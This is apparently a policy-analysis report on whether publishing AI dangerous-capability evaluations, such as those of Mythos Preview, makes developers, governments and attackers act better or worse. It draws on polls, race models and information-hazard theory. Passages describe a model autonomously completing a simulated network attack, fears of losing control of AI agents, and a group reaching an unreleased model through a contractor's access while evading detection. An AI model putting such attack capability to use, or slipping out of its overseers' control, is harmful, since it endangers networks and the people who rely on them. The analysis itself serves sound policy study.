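In 2026, several pollsters asked Americans about the pace of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives figures from before Anthropic's April announcement about Mythos Preview. YouGov asked in early May (YouGov, 2026) and again three weeks later (YouGov, 2026; sample size in Weimer, 2026, *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from after the July disclosures.

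| Poll | Dates and sample | Wording | Agree | About the right pace | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | "advancing too quickly" | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | "moving too fast" | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June; 1,604 adults | "advancing too quickly" | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September; 2,140 adults | "developing too quickly" | 64% | about 25% | 8% |

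The first and last figures are almost identical, but the answers available to respondents affect the comparison. In Pew's poll, 16% were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers account for nearly everyone. Among people who picked one of the three answers, the share saying "too quickly" was 75% in February and 66% in September. The two YouGov polls have the same problem: the apparent fall from 71% to 65% becomes a small rise, to 74%, if one leaves out the people who gave none of the three answers in the later poll.

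The best evidence about April comes from two surveys of mostly the same people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 taking part both times. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI, rather than too much or about the right amount, rose from 65% to 68%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −2 to +7 points, so there may have been no change.

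The survey could detect a large shift, since opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61% over the same period. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in the spring and 76% in the summer, so the news about Mythos Preview does not seem to have made more people aware of AI in general. Interviewing ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's announcement, so the results cannot show a response to it.

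Before and after the two disclosures, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, before either disclosure, 55% said more harm, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). That poll surveyed 1,397 adults on 19–23 March, according to EMARKETER's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026). The figure was 53% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September.

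Other polls did find more concern. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) draws on a poll from 18–21 September, shortly after Amodei's call for a slowdown. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, though the rise may have begun long before April. The public may also be dividing along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, the share worried about this rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

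Support for a pause depends heavily on which other options a poll offers. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that in a Politico poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found that most wanted to slow down and very few wanted to stop completely.

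The disclosures of 2026 did not create the large majority for slowing down AI, which already existed in July 2023. In a poll of 1,001 voters that month, reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 72% preferred slowing down and 8% wanted to speed up. The poll's sponsor was a think tank that favours caution.

All these polls record people's own views. People can learn what others know or think without changing their own minds, so the share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast could have stayed at 64% all year whether or not many more of them realised that most people agreed.

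To find out, a pollster would have to ask each person two questions: "Is AI developing too fast?" and "What percentage of Americans do you think would say yes?" The pollster would then have to repeat them after the next disclosure. It would be even more useful to ask legislators and AI company staff the same questions about their own colleagues, because they would have to act together.

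## Does learning a rival's capabilities make developers more careful or less?

A published finding, such as AISI's result for Mythos Preview, can show other companies roughly how far behind they are. A company that learns this might give up on catching up and take more care, or it might try to catch up by cutting its safety work. Formal models of technology races include both reactions.

### When ignorance is safer

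*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

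Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus the "enmity" between them. With an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

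| Maximum capability and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Development is safest when teams don't know whether they are strong or weak, because each has an even chance of winning without cutting precautions, and cutting them would put that chance at risk. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by cutting them. Once both teams' capabilities are known, the danger comes from close races, in which the leader can't take many precautions without risking its lead.

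Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information", but the second row of the table shows that more information can also help. The first column no longer applies to a company that has tested its own model. In deciding whether to publish, the company chooses between the second and third columns, and either can be safer. More competitors make the third column worse. With five teams instead of two, the 42% in the first row rises to 67%, because the top two teams are more likely to be close together.

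### How much does a small lead matter?

In that model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adapts it to two states and adds luck. A new parameter called decisiveness, m, sets how likely a small lead is to win. If the scores differ by g, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mg)). A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, any lead becomes certain to win, as in the earlier model.

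The atomic bomb project shows how decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell what extra effort would achieve. By 1942, the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take.

A fully decisive race shows why a close rival is dangerous. Suppose that Birch is 0.45 ahead of Cedar, that their enmity is 0.9, and that both know this. Birch chooses a safety level of 0.5. If Cedar lets Birch win, it gets a payoff of 0.1 when Birch succeeds, which happens half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.05. To win, Cedar would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.05, which would lower its expected payoff to slightly less than 0.05, so it does better by letting Birch win.

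If Birch chose a safety level of 0.6, Cedar could win with a level just under 0.15, which is better than the 0.06 it would expect from losing. So Birch cannot go above 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A gap of 0.09 allows a safety level of only 0.1 and leaves a 90% chance of disaster. With a gap of 0.9 or more, Birch can take every precaution.

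When each company knows only its own capability, it has to guess where it stands. With capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and the same enmity, the formula from Armstrong and colleagues sets a company's safety level at its own capability divided by 1.9. Two examples show what publicity does to the chance of disaster:

| Capabilities of Birch and Cedar | Gap | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
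|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 and 1.24 | 0.09 | 30% | 90% |
| 0.57 and 0.03 | 0.54 | 70% | 40% |

In the first row, Birch would have assumed it was comfortably ahead, but it learns from publicity that Cedar is right behind. In the second row, Birch is fairly weak and, without publicity, would have cut corners for fear of a stronger rival that doesn't exist.

In the August 2023 working version of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues plot the danger at these same settings against decisiveness (m) to find out which effect is larger on average. Publicity is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. The journal version also concludes that publicity is riskier only when decisiveness is high. When decisiveness is low, luck matters more, which reduces what a company can gain by cutting corners. Two rivals who know they are close then become much more careful,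 while a weak company that knows only its own capability changes its behaviour less.

The figure of 6 comes from one choice of enmity and capability range, and nobody has measured m for a real industry. Publicity is also not always much worse above 6. In a fully decisive race at these settings, the formulas give about a 49% chance of disaster with or without publicity.

It is unclear how much a lead of a few months matters in the race between AI developers. It matters little if customers switch whenever a better model appears, but it could decide the race if the leader can use its model to build the next one faster. A company convinced that the next few months will be decisive may cut corners even if it is wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress could increase the risk in this way.

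A large gap does not always make the company or country that is behind more careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models races between states. In its model, a laggard waits until it catches up before using a risky technology if the competitors are only moderately hostile or if the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap raises the risk when the competitors are very hostile.

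### Sputnik and the missile gap

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War examples. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and would have hundreds by 1959. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by claiming that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States responded by building missiles quickly, and by 1961, when it discovered its mistake, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. On this account, accurate information about a weak rival might have prevented a dangerous race.

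In the space race, learning of Soviet progress led the United States to speed up. Each country already knew that the other had a satellite programme, but the Americans underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower did not make speed a priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, Eisenhower gave the delayed American programme new priority, and the United States launched its own satellite in January 1958. The two countries had been close all along, and they began to race in earnest when this became public.

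Sputnik fits the model better than the missile gap does, though it shows more clearly that the Americans sped up than that they became careless. In the case of the missile gap, the United States kept building missiles for years after it learned how far ahead it was, and had more than 1,000 by 1965. The mistaken belief in a gap came partly from a public boast, so publicity without a way to check it was part of the problem.

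The bomb project raises a similar doubt. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the view that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. In these cases, bad news about a rival seems to have sped up work more than good news slowed it. By the time the good news came, the programmes had budgets and other purposes, which the models leave out.

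### Do people cut corners when they fall behind?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 online participants play a simple race game, each as a company competing against one other. In every round, players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had moved further won a prize of 100 units.

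Each Unsafe choice raised the risk of a setback, which could cost the winner everything earned in the game. A player who chose Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

The researchers registered two main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people facing a maximum risk of 90% to play more safely than those facing a maximum of 60%, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices, but it did not.

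The result in the paper's title comes from later, exploratory analysis. The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. Players who had just played Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just played Unsafe. Even this effect was weaker in the type of analysis registered in advance, where it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

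The evidence about falling behind is less robust. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next, but the difference was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with those ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these associations establishes cause and effect.

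The experiment's main limitation for the question of publication is that players in every group always knew their rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk. It therefore suggests how people react to a rival's visible behaviour, but it cannot show whether they would have been more careful without seeing it. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in the race models a disaster hurts everyone.

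### Seeing a rival stop

A company can also learn whether its rival is still advancing its AI. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask when two firms in a dangerous race will stop.

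In the model, both firms advance at the same speed until they stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Pushing the most advanced technology further risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and both know how large this risk is.

Suppose two rival firms, Birch and Cedar, are each deciding whether to continue development. Another month would increase a firm's future profits by 3% if its rival stood still, and carries a 2% risk of disaster, so the firm continues. If the monthly risk rises to 3%, the firm would rather stop as long as its rival does too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm can see immediately whether the other has stopped, neither goes past this point. If Birch stops there, Cedar sees it and has no reason to go on alone. Birch can predict this, so it can safely stop first.

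The argument fails if news of a stop arrives slowly. Birch could stop while Cedar, unaware, carries on and gains ground, so the danger would remain. The firms may then race until disaster strikes because each expects the other to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a related paper, models such a lag by assuming that outsiders see a firm's internal capabilities only later, when it deploys them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a result by Fudenberg and Koh as showing that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

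The outcome also depends on trust, because Birch may suspect that Cedar will not stop whatever happens. If this suspicion is strong, both firms race to disaster even when they would each prefer to stop together. If it is very weak, they almost certainly stop. If it is moderate, either outcome is possible, and faster news can do harm. When Birch can quickly find out whether Cedar has stopped, Birch loses little by waiting to see. Cedar can wait too, so an immediate joint stop that would have worked with slower news may fall apart, although even faster news restores it.

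This model makes a stronger case for publishing news of pauses and restarts than for publishing capability scores. Its firms need to know whether a rival is still developing its AI, and a score only shows how capable the rival's AI is. Real pauses are temporary, unlike the stops in the model, so rivals also need prompt notice of restarts. OpenAI did not give that notice after its September pause.

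### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies depend partly on what their rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

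Under this clause, how careful a rival is matters much more than its position in the race. OpenAI might have reason to relax its safeguards if a developer publishes a frightening capability and says little about safeguards, but not if the developer also presents convincing ones. The last condition limits how far OpenAI can go, but that limit depends on the least careful rival. If Cedar's safeguards are weak, OpenAI could weaken its own a great deal and still be stricter than Cedar.

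Anthropic's policy on pausing development depends on the size of its lead. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a new version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had dropped an earlier pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the rule in the fully decisive race, where a leader can be as careful as its lead allows. A competitor that publishes a result showing that it has nearly caught up could therefore remove Anthropic's commitment to pause, even if the result also shows that such models are more dangerous than previously thought. Secrecy might not preserve the commitment either, since Anthropic might overestimate a competitor that keeps its results secret, as the Americans did with Soviet missiles.

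The releases and pauses of 2026 offer little evidence that a published result made a rival speed up or slow down. Release dates are a poor guide to how careful a developer is, because a company can keep to its schedule by testing less. A better measure would be how many days each developer spends testing a finished model, and whether that number falls after a competitor announces a lead. Developers would have to publish the dates of this testing consistently.

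### Who is ahead, and how great is the danger?

The race models are about knowing who is ahead. In the first two, everyone knows that a safety level of 0.5 means a 50% chance of disaster, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the risk at every stage. But a dangerous-capability finding mostly gives developers information about the danger. Other developers learned from AISI's result that Anthropic was ahead, but also that a model could now carry out a whole simulated attack by itself.

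In these models, news of a greater danger generally makes developers more careful. In one extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues vary the damage a disaster would cause and find that average safety never falls as the damage increases. In the example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that expected a 2% monthly risk and learns that it is 4% will want to stop now instead of later, provided its rival does the same. The same report can therefore push a developer towards both more and less caution, and the models do not show which effect is stronger.

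Both race models also assume, in their basic version, that only the winner can cause a disaster, but several developers' AI models broke into real organisations in 2026. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness contribute to the risk, both sides take fewer precautions, because each benefits less from its own care. Some causes of racing also have little to do with information. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a certain market size, firms race to build human-level AI even though they can expect to be worse off if they succeed.

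The difference between knowing who is ahead and knowing the danger matters especially for governments. Suppose a government that alone has a powerful AI system gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If both have it, neither gains an advantage. Building it carries some risk of a disaster in which each government loses 100, and the risk is the same whether one or both build it.

A government that sees no great value in the system has no reason to race. If it recognises the value and puts the risk of disaster at 5%, building while its rival holds back brings a gain of 10 minus an expected loss of 5, for a total of 5, while holding back is worth 0. If its rival builds, building is worth −5 and holding back −15. The government therefore builds whatever its rival does, and when both face these payoffs they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If both put the risk at 20%, building while the rival holds back is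 worth 10 − 20 = −10. Once the risk they perceive is above 10%, each government prefers to hold back if the other does, and an agreement becomes possible.

On this reasoning, a moderately alarmed government may be more dangerous than one that is barely or extremely alarmed. Barely alarmed officials can still make rules that slow development because of ordinary worries about jobs, children or fraud. Moderately alarmed officials see AI as a source of decisive power and fear that a rival country will get it first. Only officials convinced that AI endangers whoever builds it have a strong reason to seek a joint halt. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the middle case. It suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable, and notes that critics of regulation, including the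 Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground.

One weakness of the argument is its assumption that alarm is a single scale that every government climbs in the same order. In the example, governments hold two separate beliefs, one about how much the system is worth and one about how likely it is to cause a disaster, and different findings affect each. Anthropic's April announcement about Mythos Preview gave governments a reason to want such a model. OpenAI's July announcement about its agents gave them a reason to fear losing control of one. An official who had read only the OpenAI announcement might fear the technology before wanting it.

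## Can an announcement set off the wrong response?

Companies and governments may draw different lessons from the same finding. They may also all make the same mistake, because people who want to act alike have good reason to rely on whatever they have all read.

### Relying too much on public information

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modelled people who want to make the right decision but also to match what others decide. They had financial markets in mind, but the model could also describe many banks deciding how much to spend on protection against AI-assisted attacks. The right amount depends on how great the danger is. Each bank has a private estimate of the danger, and all have read the same published estimate. Each also wants to spend about as much as the others, perhaps because shareholders compare them.

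Let r, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a bank gives to matching the others, which leaves 1 − r for getting the danger right. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by its average squared error. If the published estimate has precision a and each private one has precision b, each bank's spending follows a weighted average of the two, with this weight on the published estimate:

a / (a + b(1 − r))

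With a = 1, b = 2 and r = 0.5, each bank gives the published estimate a weight of 1/2. A bank that cared only about accuracy would give it 1/3. If the published estimate is 12 points too high, the banks on average spend as if the danger were 6 points greater than it is, because their private errors roughly cancel out but the published error affects them all. If they didn't care about matching each other, the average error would be 4 points.

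The banks are acting reasonably, because each knows that the others can't see its private estimate but have all read the published one. In the example, a bank gives the published estimate a weight of 1/3 when guessing the danger, 5/9 when guessing what the average bank believes, and 19/27 when guessing what the average bank thinks the others believe. The weight approaches 1 as this chain of beliefs about beliefs continues.

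### When would it be better to say nothing?

People may be better off with an announcement than without one, even if they overreact to it. In the example, the average squared gap between what the banks spend and what the danger warrants is 0.5 if nobody publishes an estimate and 0.375 if somebody does.

Publication can do harm only if the banks care more about matching each other and are already well informed. Suppose r is 0.75 and their private estimates are 16 times as precise as the published one (a = 1, b = 16). The banks then give the published estimate a weight of 20%, although its accuracy warrants about 6%. Publication raises the average squared gap from 0.0625 to 0.08.

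Svensson (2006) argues in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment on the original paper with the same title, that such cases are rare. He shows that making a public estimate slightly more precise does harm only if a/b is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r). That expression is at most 1/8, so private information has to be more than eight times as precise as public information, with a typical error roughly a third as large or smaller. If r is 0.5 or less, more precise public information never does harm. Svensson thought it extremely unlikely that a single trader would know that much more about the economy than a central bank.

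A developer with a finding, however, usually has to decide whether to publish it at all, rather than whether to slightly improve an existing public estimate. If there is no other public information, publishing is worse than silence whenever a is less than b(2r − 1). With r at 0.75, this happens when private information is more than twice as precise as the published estimate. Morris, Shin and Tong, in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted Svensson's conclusions but pointed out that the precision needed for publishing to be better than silence can be high when r is close to 1. Publishing is always better if the published estimate is at least as precise as the private ones.

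Most banks and hospitals have poor private information about a model because they can't run it, while its developer can run it thousands of times. On this argument, they should be better off with a published evaluation. Rival developers might be an exception. If they have tested similar models thoroughly, they may know more about the general danger than they could learn from a vague verdict such as OpenAI's "cannot rule out" for Astra.

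People also have to care more about matching others than about being right. This is hard to believe of network owners, because a break-in harms them no matter how much other owners spent on security. It is easier to believe of investors, such as those who sold shares in security companies after the Mythos leak.

The model may understate the risk because its banks know exactly how precise the published estimate is. Real readers may treat AISI's three successes in ten attempts as a 30% success rate, although so few attempts give only a rough estimate. The model also assumes that published estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, which may not be true of those from a company advertising its product.

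James and Lawler (2007) give another reason for caution in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*. They find that Morris and Shin's conclusions become considerably stronger when a central bank can act on the economy directly as well as make announcements. A developer is in a somewhat similar position, because it can restrict its model or report flaws privately to the people who can fix them.

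Morris and Shin assume that society gains nothing when people match each other, because one person's gain from it is another's loss. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, study a wider class of cases. They too find that the wish to match others makes people more sensitive to public information and the economy more volatile. But if a group benefits from acting alike, some of that sensitivity is useful. For example, two developers may be better off if both pause because of a slightly exaggerated report than if they have more accurate private estimates and only one pauses.

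### Errors that everyone shares

Private estimates may all be wrong in the same way. For example, AI evaluators who test models on simulated networks without defenders may all overestimate the danger to well-defended networks.

Morris and colleagues give an example with two people and r = 0.5. Each person's private estimate contains an error of their own and an equally large error that both share. An official body can publish its best estimate, which contains the same shared error, or a rougher one from an independent source. The best estimate is twice as precise, yet for one set of figures, the average squared error of people's decisions is about 0.39 with the best estimate and 0.35 with the rougher one. The rougher estimate does better here because it helps to correct the shared error, which the best estimate repeats.

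The result depends on the figures. With figures Svensson considers more sensible, people do much better with the best estimate. But the example gives a reason to value a second kind of test over more runs of the first. AISI could learn more about the danger to defended networks from a few attempts against active defenders than from another hundred attempts on The Last Ones.

### How a bank run starts

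An announcement can also do harm when everything in it is true and everyone interprets it correctly. A bank run is the standard example.

A hypothetical bank has 100 customers who have each deposited £100. It has lent out most of the money and could raise only £6,000 at short notice. If most customers leave their money in, each of them eventually gets £110. If they all ask for it back at once, the bank pays the first 60 in the queue and the other 40 get nothing, so a customer who joins the queue gets £60 on average, while anyone who stays out of it gets nothing.

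| | The others leave their money in | The others withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| **You leave your money in** | £110 | £0 |
| **You withdraw** | £100 | £60 |

Your best choice is to do what the other depositors do. With these figures, it is worth leaving your money in only if you are at least 86% sure that the others will, so a modest doubt about them is enough to bring down a bank whose loans are all sound.

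A private rumour may worry a customer, but when she reads a front-page story, she also knows that the other customers have read it. The story need not contain bad news about her bank. Morris and Shin mention a branch of economics that studies how people coordinate on "sunspots", signals that affect the economy only because everybody sees them and expects the others to react. Deposit insurance helps by changing the payoffs. If the government guarantees at least £100 to customers who stay, they do better to stay whatever the others do.

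Disclosure of an AI finding could set off a run on a bank that customers thought a model could break into. Even customers who trusted the bank's defences might withdraw their money because they expected others to panic. Accounts of April 2026 show little sign of this. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that German banks consulted the authorities and cyber experts, and that the Bank of England said AI risk testing had intensified. These are sensible precautions that a bank can take without harming other banks.

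A finding could also break up a useful arrangement between developers. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) describes a "norm hazard", in which information upsets people's expectations of each other and moves a group to a worse equilibrium. In a society with little corruption, people may do best by being honest and trusting. If they learn that corruption is more common than they thought, honest people may feel taken advantage of and stop being honest. Similarly, suppose five developers each keep their strongest hacking tools off the open market as long as they think the others do. An accurate report that one of them has been selling such tools could lead the other four to start, even if all four would have preferred not to.

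The arrangement might survive even if all five already know about the sales, as long as nobody mentions them. Bostrom calls the danger of mentioning them a "recognition hazard", because some useful pretences last only until shared knowledge becomes common knowledge. In his example, two gentlemen are in a small room and one breaks wind. Both know it, but they can avoid embarrassment if neither acknowledges it. Similarly, a developer that privately knows about a rival's sales can ignore them, but once newspapers report them, its investors may ask why it is still holding back.

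But if nobody reports the sales, nobody can punish the seller, and other developers may be tempted to start selling too. Reports are more likely to protect the arrangement if customers or regulators are ready to act on them.

### Spreading a method and drawing attention

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Publishing the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint of a bomb creates what he calls a data hazard, because it gives readers the details they need to do harm. An idea hazard can arise from the general idea alone, because someone with enough skill may be able to work out the details after learning that something is possible.

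Information that is already public can still be hazardous. An attacker has to search through countless ways to do harm, and an expert who points out the most promising one creates an attention hazard by shortening that search. Attempts at secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom recalls that *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. By withholding the details of unfixed flaws in April, Anthropic mostly avoided a data hazard, but it still told attackers that AI could find such flaws. Its refusal to sell the model may also have made it look more desirable.

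Bostrom only catalogues these hazards and does not estimate how common or serious they are. For AI evaluations, that probably depends on the attacker.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied the ordinary cybercrime underground using a collection of more than 100 million posts from its forums and chat channels. They found a lot of interest in AI but little disruption. New kinds of attack rarely come from this underground, which mostly relies on ready-made tools. AI coding assistants have mainly helped people who were already skilled, while beginners still find ready-made scripts more useful. An attacker who relies on such tools could gain a lot from a working exploit, but would gain little from learning that an unavailable model can write one.

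Hughes and colleagues did not focus on government hackers or serious organised crime groups. These attackers may have the staff and money to develop a method themselves, so they could make more use of the news that one exists. Holding back the details therefore protects less well against the most capable attackers.

Policy papers tend to distinguish between warning others about a dangerous capability and sharing the methods for drawing it out. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests that a company or country may have an interest in warning others that a new system creates a global risk of criminal misuse, so that they can reduce the risk. It treats methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities as more sensitive. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) likewise cautions that detailed methods shared within a network of government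 AI safety institutes could leak to criminals.

### Have published findings helped attackers?

Attackers noticed the Mythos announcement. Researchers at the security company Sophos, which monitors underground forums, report in *AI in the underground* that the announcement started discussions involving established members. Some were sceptical, while many speculated about what they could do with AI. But this interest was not new, as Sophos had seen a rise since the start of January in offers to hire or work with people who could use AI for crime. Sophos did not verify forum members' claims about what their tools could do.

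The case closest to a harmful response was unauthorized access to the model itself. ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online group got into Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. They used a contractor's access and guessed the model's online location with information from a data breach at another company, Mercor. The group reportedly avoided using the model for cybersecurity work to reduce the risk of detection. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond an outside supplier's systems.

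The announcement may have encouraged the group, but its members already made a habit of looking for unreleased models and reportedly had access to others from Anthropic. They might have tried to get into this one anyway, especially because Fortune had reported its existence in March.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved Mythos-class models or the related Claude Fable models, and it was a case of illicit distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another without permission. This is mildly reassuring about access to the strongest models, but it is little evidence about the effects of publication, because someone inspired to try an attack by reading about Mythos Preview would probably have used a model that was easier to get, from Anthropic or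 another company.

No public report appears to trace a particular attack to a published AI evaluation. But attackers seldom explain where they got their ideas, and an investigator who finds AI-written code on a hacked machine can't tell whether the attacker had read a system card. Harm from a published method would be easier to detect, because investigators could look for the same prompts or exploit code in later attacks. Researchers could look for an attention hazard by checking whether forum members began trying a technique soon after an evaluator described it, and whether they tried it more often than similar techniques that no evaluator had mentioned.

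### What happens after a false alarm?

Warnings can also lose their effect if nothing seems to come of them. Research on storm warnings is mixed on how much false alarms matter in practice, but it can be rational to pay less attention after a few.

Suppose a hospital thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful, in which case half its warnings come true, or to exaggerate, in which case only a tenth do. The hospital therefore gives the first warning a 30% chance of coming true. If precautions cost a fifth of the loss they would prevent, they are worth taking when that chance is above 20%, so the hospital acts. After one false alarm, it gives the next warning a 24% chance and still acts. After two, it gives the third warning a 19% chance and ignores it.

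False alarms may do even more damage where people need to act together. Suppose Birch still trusts the warnings but sees a 60% chance that Cedar has stopped listening to them. Birch then sees at most a 40% chance that Cedar will pause. With the payoffs in the first pause game, it needs at least a 50% chance, so it doesn't pause. If everyone saw the earlier warnings fail, everyone has reason to wonder whether the others still listen.

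Some people used the past to dismiss the Mythos announcement. Planet Earth and Beyond's *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is*, a sceptical newsletter article, reports that David Sacks accused Anthropic of having a history of "scare tactics". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* is milder. It says Anthropic's caution may be justified, but compares it with OpenAI's release strategy, describes "elements of a publicity stunt", and points out that society adjusted to the flaws of earlier language models.

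Other critics raised objections that did not depend on earlier warnings. According to the newsletter, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute complained that the announcement was vague and lacked the measurements needed to verify its claims, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that smaller models could already do the same things. More evidence could answer these objections, but it might do less to persuade someone who had stopped listening to Anthropic.

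Warning fatigue did not stop the Treasury and the Federal Reserve from calling in the bank chiefs on the day of the announcement. But officials had already been discussing the model with Anthropic, so their response is weak evidence of how people react to a public warning. Researchers could test for warning fatigue by showing network managers a new AI warning, after first reminding a random half of them of earlier warnings that came to nothing. If the reminded managers were less willing to pay for precautions, that would be evidence of fatigue.

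It can also be hard to tell whether a warning was a false alarm. If no major attack with a model like Mythos Preview happens, critics may conclude that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, while its partners may say they fixed the flaws in time. Anthropic's promised disclosures will help settle this as fixes become available, by letting outsiders check whether the flaws were real and how much damage an attacker could have done with them.

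## What must a published finding contain for others to act on it?

A finding is more likely to lead to joint action if readers believe it, can compare it with a clear threshold, and have agreed beforehand what to do when a model crosses that threshold. People who think the developer is exaggerating won't act on the finding, even if it is accurate. People who believe it may still disagree about whether the danger justifies stopping work, or may not know what anyone else will do.

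### Why believe a developer's warning?

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it and listeners can't check it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous. If the developer would warn about the model whether or not it was dangerous, because warnings attract customers, the regulator should still put the chance at 30% after hearing the warning. If the developer would warn about every dangerous model and half of the harmless ones, the chance rises to 0.3/0.65, or about 46%.

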